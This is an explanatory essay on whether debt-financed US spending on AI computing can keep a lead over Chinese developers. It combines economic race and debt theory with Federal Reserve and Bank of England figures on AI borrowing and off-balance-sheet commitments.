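# The US–China AI race and whether debt-financed investment can hold a technological lead

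## The question and the background it needs

Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The American companies are ahead and are spending heavily to stay there. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that the largest of them would spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2 percent of US GDP. They and many smaller firms are borrowing to pay for the expansion. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had counted more than $680 billion of new debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times the total for 2023.

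Chinese developers have much less money and far fewer advanced chips, partly because of US export controls, which ban sales of such chips abroad or require a license for them. They still release comparable models within months of American developers. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months and the American advantage in computing capacity at roughly seven to one. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text models and cost 40 percent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. Opus 4.8 had been the American developer Anthropic's flagship model until the month before.

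China remains close behind the United States in AI with a seventh of the computing power. This may mean that the extra American computing power makes very little difference, or that the United States would already have lost its lead without it. The figures are consistent with both explanations. Whether the borrowers can repay is a separate question that also can't be settled from these figures. A crash in data-centre finance and a Chinese victory could each happen without the other.

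### How money turns into capability

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training run adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. The computing power needed for this is called compute. Most of it comes from specialised chips, housed by the tens of thousands in data centres. Engineers measure a data centre's size by the electricity it draws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion to build per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion of that goes on computing hardware and the other $14 billion on everything else, including the building, electrical and cooling equipment, labour and land.

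The hardware is also the part that ages fastest. In a model of a one-gigawatt centre, Epoch AI spreads each purchase over its working life using a capital recovery factor, the share of the price that the owner must earn back every year. The standard formula is r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the number of years in use. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. Including running costs, the centre costs about $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Part of the risk in lending against a data centre is therefore that its chips stop being useful sooner than expected.

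AI developers use compute to train models, to run finished models for customers, which the industry calls inference, and to run research experiments, which include small trial runs, tests of new methods, and models that are never released. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and the combined total for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inference brings in revenue now, while research and training bring it in later if at all, so a developer short of chips has to choose between serving current customers and developing its next model.

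The training run that produces a named model takes up a surprisingly small share of a company's research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share at about 10 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, the estimates are 23 percent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12 percent of $216 million at Z.ai. Most of the money goes to finding out what works, so a follower who can learn the answer from the leader might skip much of the search. Followers would then spend a larger share on final runs, as MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies, which seems right.

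A developer can build a better model by using more chips or better methods. Improvement in methods, called algorithmic progress, lets it reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers combine the two as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. A developer with one seventh of its rival's chips but methods three times as efficient has three sevenths of its rival's effective compute.

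Capital expenditure is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Free cash flow is the cash from its operations minus capital expenditure. A company with negative free cash flow must borrow, sell shares or draw down savings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the five largest American cloud companies together on course for negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects their free cash flow to bottom out near minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Brill manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt.

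A company's bonds count as recorded debt, but it can also raise money through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. If the project fails, the lenders have a claim on the project, and on the parent company only as far as it has promised to pay. Such promises, along with leases that have not yet begun, are off-balance-sheet commitments, which are binding but not included in the company's recorded debt. When lenders doubt that a borrower will repay, they demand a higher credit spread, the extra interest the borrower pays above the rate on government bonds of the same length.

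### The companies

On the American side, the hyperscalers own most of the data centres. These are the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. According to Brill, all of them except Microsoft have issued debt this year. Google and Meta also build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models too, but they rent hardware from the cloud companies and own very little themselves. SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, trains its own models and rents data-centre capacity to competitors. Nvidia designs the chips that most of the industry depends on, and it is among the companies whose guarantees and other commitments the Federal Reserve has begun to count.

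DeepSeek is the Chinese developer best known abroad, for capable models that cost little to run. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud company, makes the Qwen family. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that other developers had built more than 100,000 Qwen variants by March 2026, based on a count from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. Z.ai is a start-up that listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required it to disclose its finances. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, designs China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips, though far fewer of them are made.

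American companies plan to spend far more on AI than their Chinese rivals. Kyle Chan of Brookings, a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Four American hyperscalers planned to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Leading American developers tend to keep their best models closed and charge for access, while many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This difference may be shrinking, since Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that Chinese developers have recently begun to keep some of their best models closed.

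### Four links in the argument

For borrowing to keep the United States ahead, and to be worth it, four things have to be true:

1. Debt buys compute.
2. Compute buys capability.
3. Rivals cannot match that capability soon.
4. The lead earns enough money, or enough strategic advantage, to justify its cost.

Debt adds computing capacity only if data centres can be built and connected to power. The Carnegie Endowment lists grid capacity, permits and political opposition as tightening constraints in the United States, and borrowers still owe interest on a half-finished site while it waits for electricity. Lenders may also become less willing to fund construction. Brill reports that investors now ask for faster repayment and prefer completed projects to those still being built. Oracle's credit spread has already widened because of its financing needs.

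Sources disagree about how much capability the compute then produces. Anthropic argues that most past gains in performance came from using more compute, and that compute is also needed to run the experiments that find better algorithms, so an advantage in chips compounds. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes a smaller effect, because researchers can run more experiments side by side but many steps have to wait for earlier ones. A leading American developer with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might therefore do research only 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of its compute advantage. A lead in compute would not produce a lead in capability if returns fell off faster than that, or if the next big improvement turned out to be an idea that anyone could test with little compute.

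A follower's lag behind the leader can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. If a Chinese model released in November equals an American one from March, this gap is eight months. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has now. Nobody can observe it until the follower gets there, and it may differ from the backward-looking gap. It will be longer if the leader's recent progress is harder to reproduce, and shorter if the follower finds a way to copy it.

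Followers can copy by reading published research, stealing weights, or practising distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parrack argues that if China can absorb most of the American advantage overnight in these ways, the lead is "functionally illusory". How much of China's progress came from copying is unsettled. Anthropic grants that Chinese developers have world-class talent but says distillation and gaps in the export controls explain how close they are to American developers. It argues that stopping distillation and closing those gaps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has an interest in this view because it competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter controls. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, gave more weight to the talent, infrastructure and resources behind Kimi K3 in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats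 up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). The disagreement matters for any forecast because a developer that got close by its own efforts could overtake the leader, while one that mainly copies needs someone ahead of it to copy from.

Even if American models stay several months better, customers still have to be willing to pay for the difference. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98 percent of customers, a gain of one or two percent is not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. His figures are a guess, but the worry is common. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. However, Anthropic points out that businesses have been slower to adopt China's open-weight models than closed frontier ones.

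A strategic advantage, such as a stronger military, could make the investment worthwhile for the country even if sales do not justify the cost. But it would help repay lenders only if the government paid the company for it.

### A lead in what?

Being ahead can mean having the best model, having the most compute, using AI most widely across the economy, or putting it to military use. A country can be ahead in one of these and behind in another.

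A country can have the best model without having the most compute, because a single training run needs only a small part of a nation's chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls are less effective at stopping one training run than at holding back a whole ecosystem. A Chinese developer can gather enough chips to train a model as good as an American one and still lack the chips to serve it to hundreds of millions of people. Parrack therefore considers compute the main American advantage, ahead of the few months' lead in research. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run roughly nine times as many AI workers as China.

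Adoption depends on price, convenience and habit as much as on quality. DW reports that Chinese models are already in use across Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices, and Luong's count of Qwen variants suggests that many developers outside China use them too. Even Anthropic, which considers model intelligence the most important part of the competition, accepts that China could make up for weaker models by integrating them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

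Military advantage depends on the systems armed forces use. Anthropic writes that China's military is buying commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A model that is months behind the frontier but already in service may be more useful to a commander than a better one that no procurement office has approved.

Borrowed money affects some of these leads more directly than others. It buys compute almost directly and better models less directly, but it has little effect on how quickly hospitals, factories and armies change the way they work.

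### Four ways it could end

If "the lead" means the most capable models, there are four combinations of outcomes.

| | Lenders get their money back | Lenders take losses |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States keeps the lead** | American models stay ahead and customers pay enough for them to cover the loans. | American models stay ahead, but prices fall or chips go out of date before the loans are due, and new owners buy the data centres at a discount. |
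| **The United States loses the lead** | Chinese developers draw level or pass, and American data centres earn their keep by running whichever models customers want. | Cheap Chinese equivalents take the customers whose payments were to service the loans, and American developers cannot fund their next models. |

The United States could lose its lead and the borrowers could still repay their debt, because a data centre can earn rent from running anyone's models. SpaceX already rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there are plenty of other customers. An American cloud company can also charge for running a Chinese open-weight model, if the law allows it.

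A technological lead can likewise survive its owner's bankruptcy. Insolvency changes who holds the chips, the model weights and the staff contracts, and a buyer who pays a fraction of the original price may run the same data centre at a profit. How long the lead would last is less certain. Chips age within a few years and rivals keep advancing, so if a default deterred lenders from financing the next generation of data centres, the United States could lose its position some time after the first creditors had settled.

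## What economic theory says about technological leads and debt

Economists have mostly studied technological leads as races between firms for a patent. In some models the leader is so secure that rivals give up, and in others followers overtake. These results depend on the models' assumptions, so which results apply to AI depends on which assumptions it meets. A separate body of theory examines how debt changes the way a company competes.

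### Races in which the follower gives up

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) found conditions under which any lead, however small, is enough to make a rival drop out. In their simplest model, two firms pursue one patent, and one starts slightly earlier. Each firm pays a fixed cost per month, and its chance of making the discovery in a given month rises with the total time it has spent on research. Research would be profitable for one firm alone, but if both carried on until one won, both would expect to lose money.

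The follower drops out immediately, even though luck might have given it the patent. It can foresee that, as the two firms gain experience, the leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a rival. After that, the leader will never leave, and the follower can expect only losses. Fudenberg and colleagues call this result ε-preemption, after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

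The result depends on the follower having no way to gain experience faster than the leader. In a second version of the model, research has two stages, a preliminary invention and a finished design. A follower that gets lucky with the preliminary invention becomes the favourite, and the original leader may quit. In a third version, each firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay, and can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. A follower one step behind may then take two steps and catch up before the leader can react, while a follower two steps behind still gives up.

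This threat stops the leader from relaxing. Suppose the patent is worth 100, a sprint costs 20, and the leader is one step from the finish with its rival one step behind. If the leader always went slowly, the rival would always sprint, because sprinting would give it an even chance of the patent, worth 50. So the leader goes slowly only 40 percent of the time, at random, which reduces the expected value of the rival's sprint to the 20 it costs. If the patent were worth 200, the leader would go slowly only 20 percent of the time. A bigger prize makes close competitors work harder, but it doesn't bring a rival that is two steps behind back into the race.

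AI research fits the versions that allow leapfrogging better than the simplest version. The research proceeds in stages, and developers often learn what a competitor has done only when it releases a model months later. Chinese developers are still investing heavily despite being behind, which they would not do under ε-preemption. AI also has no single patent to win, so the second-best AI model can still earn money. A government may want a domestic AI industry whether or not it is profitable.

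When the firms start out even, the early burst of competition uses up, on average, the profits that the eventual monopolist would have earned. This finding should worry lenders even if the AI race has a winner, because the winner could take the whole market and still have spent as much as the market was worth.

### Why a better-funded follower can be the real favourite

A lead in a race doesn't always make a rival quit. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, modelled two players who take turns choosing how much to spend on moving towards a finishing line. The winner often behaves as if it had no competitor. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how heavily each discounts future money, how efficiently each turns spending into progress, and how far each has to go. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains that a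 player further from the finish can still make the other give up if it values the prize enough, because the nearer player knows that its rival would outdo any effort it could reasonably make.

State backing could affect both the value of AI leadership and the discount rate. Suppose two developers each expect leadership to be worth $100 billion in five years. It is worth $57 billion today to the developer with a 12 percent cost of capital and $82 billion to the one with state-supported funding at 4 percent, so the second can justify spending more. It can justify spending more still if its government also values the technology for military reasons. The second developer may therefore be able to keep investing for longer even if it is months behind, provided that the state support is real and large enough.

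Vickers also covers races in which one side only wants to stop the other from winning. This aim gives that side some strategic advantage. A US government determined to keep China from leading would be in a similar position, but US companies would not, because their lenders need them to make money.

These models leave out uncertainty about research outcomes. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added it and found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. A laboratory test of the theory, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, gave it only limited support. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. A laboratory game is very different from an AI company's investment decisions, but the result is a reason to doubt that a follower will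 quit just because the theory predicts it.

### Races that start again with each generation

AI developers compete over one generation of models after another, so a firm that loses one race can try again in the next. Vickers models such a sequence of races and finds that one firm can become increasingly dominant when firms compete intensely for customers, while the lead can pass from one firm to another when competition is milder.

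Fierce competition can help a technological leader stay ahead. If customers buy whichever product offers the best value, a follower that narrows the gap without closing it may gain nothing, while a leader that widens it can charge more. In AI, if customers see rival models as close substitutes, American companies have a strong incentive to protect their lead. But they can charge only for the difference in quality, so they could stay ahead for years on margins too thin to repay their lenders.

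Philippe Aghion and co-authors including Harris and Vickers later built similar ideas into models of economic growth. In their step-by-step models, a firm has to catch up with the leader before passing it. Firms innovate hardest when they are level, because a small improvement lets them escape the competition. A laggard has less reason to innovate if catching up would only lead to a price war. A little imitation can speed up progress by keeping firms close together, but too much discourages them from innovating.

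The step-by-step assumption fits AI only partly. All developers need much of the same engineering knowledge, but followers can get some of it from published papers and open-weight models without repeating the work. Easy copying also weakens the leader's reason to invest. An American developer that expects rivals to match each model within weeks will struggle to show a lender how it will make a profit.

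### Why latecomers can catch up, and sometimes overtake

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries which industrialised late had certain advantages, such as being able to adopt the latest technology without going through every stage of its development. But they needed a lot of capital at once, which large banks helped provide in Germany and the state in Russia. A latecomer can benefit only if the technology is available and someone is willing to pay for it on a large scale.

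China meets these conditions unevenly. AI methods cross borders easily, but export controls restrict the most important machinery, advanced chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), a law article, disputes what it calls the "durable lead assumption", arguing that AI capabilities spread too fast for anyone to keep an advantage. It cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This shows convergence on that test, but it doesn't show how long the remaining lag is, because gaining two points may take a week or a year, depending on how hard the unsolved questions are.

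Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon argue in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993) that a leading country's success can lead to its being overtaken. In their model, two countries can produce food or manufactured goods. Manufacturers become more productive with practice, and what they learn spreads within their own country but not abroad. Most of the time this widens the lead, because the country that makes more manufactured goods also learns more.

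Then a new technology arrives that has more potential than the old one but is less productive at first, and experience with the old one doesn't help much in using it. The leading country's firms see no reason to switch. Firms in the lagging country pay lower wages, so they can use the new technology profitably straight away. In the model, if people spend 60 percent of their income on manufactured goods and each country specialises fully, the leader's wages are 1.5 times the follower's, so the follower can profitably adopt a technology that starts out only a little more than two-thirds as productive as the leader's mature one. As its firms gain experience, they may overtake the leader's.

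Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for this:

1. Wages in the leading country are much higher than in the lagging one.
2. The new technology looks unproductive at first to experienced producers.
3. Experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one.
4. The new technology eventually becomes much more productive than the old one.

Chips could have the same role in the AI race that wages have in the model. American developers have plenty of computing power and can use methods that need a lot of it, while Chinese developers have a stronger reason to look for methods that need less. If one of those methods turned out to have more potential, China might get a head start on it.

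However, the third condition is hard to meet. An American data centre can run most new methods as well as old ones, and a method that gets more out of each chip is especially useful to whoever has the most chips. The assumption that knowledge stays in one country also doesn't fit AI well. If a Chinese developer publishes a breakthrough, American developers can adopt it. They are also large enough to try several approaches at once, whereas each firm in the model is too small to benefit from what the whole country will learn. A method that needed different hardware would be more dangerous for American borrowers, because they would still owe money on the old hardware.

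Brezis and colleagues suggested in 1993 that Japan might be overtaking the United States. It did not, which is a reason to avoid applying their theory too confidently.

### How many months a compute advantage buys

None of these models gives a lead in months. A simple calculation can, if capability depends only on effective compute and two developers' effective compute grows at the same rate. Call the leader's effective compute L, the follower's F, and the yearly growth factor g. After t years the follower has F × g^t. It reaches the leader's present level when F × g^t = L. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

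lag in years = ln(L / F) / ln(g)

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute and both grow twelvefold each year, perhaps because hardware quadruples and methods become three times as efficient. The follower then lags by ln(10) / ln(12) = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If the leader now doubles its compute, the lag grows by only ln(2) / ln(12) years, or about 3.3 months.

Growth estimates vary, so it helps to try several. The slowest rate here, fourfold a year, would apply if hardware grew as in the example and methods stopped improving. The fastest, thirtyfold, is a guess at the rate if research sped up sharply.

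| Leader's advantage in effective compute | Lag if growth is 4 times a year | Lag if growth is 12 times a year | Lag if growth is 30 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 2.4 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | 10.8 months | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 7 to 1 | 16.8 months | 9.4 months | 6.9 months |
| 10 to 1 | 19.9 months | 11.1 months | 8.1 months |

When progress is faster, the same gap in compute produces a shorter lag, because the follower needs less time to reach the leader's current level. But the leader also achieves more each month, so a seven-month lag in a fast-moving field can be as serious as a seventeen-month lag in a slow one.

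Dan Wang estimates that the United States has seven times China's computing capacity and a lead of six to nine months. If both sides' methods are equally good, the same formula gives growth by a factor of 13 to 49 a year. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 between leading developers, the factor is 5 to 12. The lower range seems easier to believe, which suggests that the national ratio is the wrong one to use, or that Chinese developers are making up some of the difference by copying.

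The calculation suggests that borrowing buys only a short lead. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, doubling a five-gigawatt fleet would cost about $220 billion. This would add 3.3 months to the lead at twelvefold annual growth. To keep those months, the leader would have to maintain a fleet twice as large as it would otherwise have had in every later year. A one-off loan can't do that because the chips wear out or go out of date, and any debt not repaid by then outlasts the advantage.

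Even if lenders stopped lending, a lead would take time to disappear. Suppose the leader starts with ten times as much hardware as the follower but can afford only to replace what wears out, while the follower quadruples its hardware every year. If both have the same methods, the follower would catch up in ln(10) / ln(4) years, or about 20 months. It would take longer if export controls kept the follower from buying chips that fast.

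The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps defined earlier are equal only when both sides grow at the same rate. If the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold each year and the follower's grows tenfold, the forward-looking gap is longer than the backward-looking one and widens by almost a month a year. Measuring only the age of the follower's capabilities would therefore underestimate how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level.

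### How copying and concentration shorten the lag

Effective compute depends on methods as well as hardware, so a follower can narrow the gap without buying any chips. Suppose again that the leader has ten times as much hardware and that methods become three times as efficient each year. If the follower's methods are a year behind, the leader's advantage in effective compute is thirty to one and the lag is about 16 months. If the follower can adopt the leader's methods as soon as they appear, the lag falls to 11 months, though the hardware gap remains.

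Distillation can reduce even that part. If it lets a follower match the leader's capability with a third of the compute, a ten-to-one compute disadvantage becomes 3.3 to one and the lag falls to just under six months. If the follower needs only a tenth, the compute gap no longer adds to the lag, which is then just the time the copying takes. Experiments have to determine how much compute distillation saves.

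Total compute also differs from the compute used to train a single model. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research budget and 23 percent of MiniMax's. If a leader and a follower divided their budgets the same way, a tenfold advantage in total compute would shrink to about 4.3 to one in final runs. At twelvefold annual growth, that would cut the follower's lag from 11 months to seven.

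This leaves the follower with fewer chips for customers and experiments. A country can concentrate its compute on one developer for the same reason, which leaves its other developers with less. So the ratio for final runs is a better guide to how soon a follower can match a particular model than national totals are.

### Why debt can make a company more aggressive

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they have invested but don't have to cover a bankrupt company's debts. *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (Brander and Lewis, 1986) showed how this can make an indebted company compete harder. In its model, two firms choose how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before they know whether conditions will be good or bad. If a firm can't pay its debts, its lenders take whatever it has earned, so its shareholders care only about the outcomes in which it survives. The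 more the firm borrows, the better conditions must be for it to survive. Extra output is usually most profitable in good conditions, such as when demand is strong, so a firm with more debt chooses to produce more.

Debt can also lead shareholders to favour risky investments that lower a company's expected earnings. Suppose a company owes $100 billion. Without a new data centre, it will earn $150 billion if demand for AI booms and $100 billion if it slumps, and the two are equally likely. With the data centre, it will earn $210 billion in a boom but only $20 billion in a slump. The data centre lowers expected earnings from $125 billion to $115 billion, so a company without debt wouldn't build it. The indebted company's shareholders would, because they get $110 billion instead of $50 billion in a boom and nothing in a slump either way. The lenders would bear the loss if demand slumped.

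In Brander and Lewis's model, this aggression can benefit the company as a whole. A rival that sees the debt expects the borrower to produce a lot, so it cuts its own output and the borrower gains market share. If lenders foresee this, they charge for the extra risk in advance. Even then, at least a small amount of debt is worthwhile, because the gain from the rival's lower output outweighs the cost.

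The strategy depends on the rival retreating. A Chinese developer with state support may prefer to keep producing at a loss, in which case the American borrower has expanded too much and gained nothing. The rivals most likely to respond are other American companies, and several of those have been borrowing too. Brander and Lewis found that when all firms borrow, they all move further from the output that would maximise their joint profits. This could give the country more data centres and cheaper AI than it would otherwise have had, but it also exposes lenders to more capacity competing for the same customers.

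The theory has two weaknesses as a description of AI. Brander and Lewis assume that each firm already has a fixed amount of equipment, whereas AI companies are borrowing mainly to buy more of it. Economists also disagree about whether debt makes firms compete more or less aggressively. *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts* models lenders who know less than the borrower and design their contracts accordingly. In that model, the resulting financing costs outweigh the push towards aggression, so firms with debt compete less hard. Povel and Raith (2004) list models with each result and one in which either can happen. It is safer to conclude that debt changes how a company competes than that it always makes the company bolder.

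### Why debt can stop a company from investing

In 1977 the finance scholar Stewart Myers described a problem later called debt overhang. A company with too much debt may turn down worthwhile investments because most of the benefit would go to its existing lenders.

Suppose another company owes $100 billion. Its existing business will be worth either $150 billion or $50 billion, with equal odds. It can spend $30 billion on an upgrade that is certain to return $40 billion. If shareholders put up the money, they receive the $40 billion in the good case. In the bad case the company still can't cover its debts, and the whole return goes to the lenders. On average the shareholders would get back $20 billion for their $30 billion, so they refuse, and the company passes up a certain profit of $10 billion.

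An AI developer might be in this position after a disappointing year. It could have a good plan for its next model but be unable to raise money for it, because most of the benefit would go to earlier lenders rather than new investors. A state-backed rival could keep going because its government could provide new money regardless of whether earlier lenders would benefit, though it might waste the money.

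Lenders can relieve debt overhang by agreeing to accept less than they are owed or by swapping their loans for shares. The company can also put the upgrade in a special-purpose vehicle, so that whoever finances it has the first claim on its earnings. In the example, a new lender could advance the $30 billion and recover it from the $40 billion return, and the shareholders would have no reason to object. This is a legitimate use of special-purpose vehicles, which critics of the AI boom tend to distrust. It works only if the new project can pay for itself, and it works less well if the parent company has guaranteed the loan.

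The two effects can occur in the same company. Heavy debt makes shareholders keen on gambles that pay off only in a boom, and reluctant to put their own money into safe improvements that would mostly protect lenders in a slump. An indebted developer might therefore build too much while lenders are still optimistic and too little afterwards.

### Why a borrower may be easier to wear down

Lenders often threaten to stop funding a company that performs badly, to give its managers a reason to do well. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, pointed out that this threat also gives rivals a reason to make the company perform badly. A competitor with enough cash can cut prices until the borrower misses its targets and its lenders stop funding it. Lenders can reduce this danger by promising to tolerate poor results for longer, but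 that gives the managers less reason to do well.

A Chinese developer could do this to an American one by giving away a model that is nearly as good, even if it only wanted to win users or national prestige. The free model would take revenue from the borrower, and would do the most damage if it arrived shortly before a large loan fell due. Brill reports that investors now want faster repayment, which is worrying because short loans give a rival more chances to force a crisis.

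It isn't clear that the Chinese side can bear losses for longer, however. Alphabet and Microsoft earn large sums from established businesses, and the American hyperscalers' planned spending is many times Alibaba's. They could outlast most Chinese start-ups in a price war. OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller data-centre companies have fewer resources of their own, but richer partners may be willing to support them. State backing gives Chinese companies the advantage only if Beijing is prepared to cover losses for longer than American parent companies and their shareholders are.

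### Where the disagreement remains

The value of a lead depends on whether the AI race has an end point. Some people expect that AI will eventually take over most AI research, and that the first developer to reach this point will pull away from the rest. If they are right, even 3.3 extra months could decide the outcome, and the United States might consider the money well spent even if the lenders were never repaid. If competitors instead soon match each new generation of AI, the same months are worth only the extra profit the leader can earn before its rivals catch up. The models described here are compatible with either view because they take the size of the prize as given.

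They also take as given how easily knowledge spreads and how much a government will pay to stay in the race. Nobody can derive these from first principles, nor can anyone derive how much debt American companies have really taken on or how much of it they could service through a bad year.

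## What company accounts and central banks show about the borrowing

In 2026, borrowing for AI became one of the largest uses of the American corporate bond market. The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of this borrowing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, in "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout", a new section of its Financial Stability Report of 13 November. According to Lichtenberg, this borrowing makes up about 31 percent of the year's investment-grade debt from companies outside finance, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. Rating agencies consider investment-grade companies unlikely to default.

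The Fed also estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt for advanced computing is outstanding. Much of it is probably less than a year old, so lenders have little experience of how it performs in a slump. The total excludes private loans from investment funds, which the Fed could not fully measure.

The Bank of England gives a smaller figure for the year because it counts fewer borrowers. It expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The industry is borrowing more than the British government when chipmakers and data-centre operators are included.

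Borrowing also seems to be running ahead of earlier projections. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* cites a 2025 Morgan Stanley estimate that AI infrastructure would need $1.5 trillion of outside capital between 2025 and 2028, or $375 billion a year. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites a larger industry estimate of more than $5 trillion of spending over five years, about half of it financed externally, or roughly $500 billion a year. Borrowing passed both annual averages in the first ten months of 2026. The comparison is rough, because some new debt replaces old debt and companies may hold some of the money as cash.

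### Why $3 trillion of commitments is not $3 trillion of debt

The Fed examined the off-balance-sheet commitments of seven firms: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. They have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet begun and made more than $2 trillion of other commitments. These other commitments are mainly take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered, and residual-value guarantees, which are promises to cover the shortfall if an asset later sells for less than an agreed price. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in a speech on 16 November that the same firms' recorded debt would exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) has it passing that level by the end of June.

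These numbers add up to $3.8 trillion, but that total overstates what the seven firms owe because the Fed didn't discount the commitments. It counted a dollar of rent due in 2040 the same as a dollar of debt due tomorrow. At an interest rate of 6 percent, a promise to pay $1 trillion in equal yearly instalments over 15 years is worth about $650 billion today.

Guarantees may also cost nothing. A company that guarantees a building's resale value pays only if the value falls below the guaranteed amount, and then only the shortfall, so Barr described the total as a potential maximum. Leases and supply contracts will cost money, but the company gets a data centre or electricity in return, which it would have had to buy anyway if its business grew as planned. The risk is that it must pay even if its business doesn't grow.

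Adding up commitments across an industry can also count the same building twice. If a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data centre and Oracle signs a lease that covers the repayments, the developer has a debt and Oracle has a commitment, but there is only one data centre to pay for.

The Bank of England combined debt and commitments and arrived at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) describes this as a measure of obligations that could create exposure, not a tally of losses. The British and American totals are close partly by coincidence. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the Bank's hyperscalers as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, so the Bank's total includes SpaceX but not Nvidia or Broadcom.

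The growth of these commitments is more worrying than their total. Barr said they have grown faster than recorded debt, so anyone who watches only the debt will underestimate how exposed the companies are to a fall in demand for AI.

### Companies that can pay from profits, and companies that can't

The five largest cloud companies were in very different financial condition when the borrowing boom began. Their annual results for 2025, the last year before bond sales surged, are below. Microsoft's financial year ended in June and Oracle's in May.

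| Company | Cash from operations, 2025 | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $165 billion | $91 billion | $73 billion |
| Amazon | $139 billion | $128 billion | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | $136 billion | $65 billion | $72 billion |
| Meta | $116 billion | $72 billion | $44 billion |
| Oracle | $21 billion | $21 billion | –$0.4 billion |

Together the companies had about $200 billion left over in 2025. Brill's forecast of a $200 billion shortfall in 2027 would mean a swing of $400 billion in two years. Most of the swing comes from rising investment rather than falling income. Operations at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta brought in $556 billion in 2025. If that income grew by 17 percent, it would cover the $650 billion they planned to invest in 2026 but leave nothing for dividends or share buybacks.

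Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could stop borrowing if they built more slowly, and lenders know it. In February 2026, Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in London, which few companies could do. Amazon has less cash to spare because its warehouses and delivery network also need investment. In 2025, it spent 92 percent of its operating cash.

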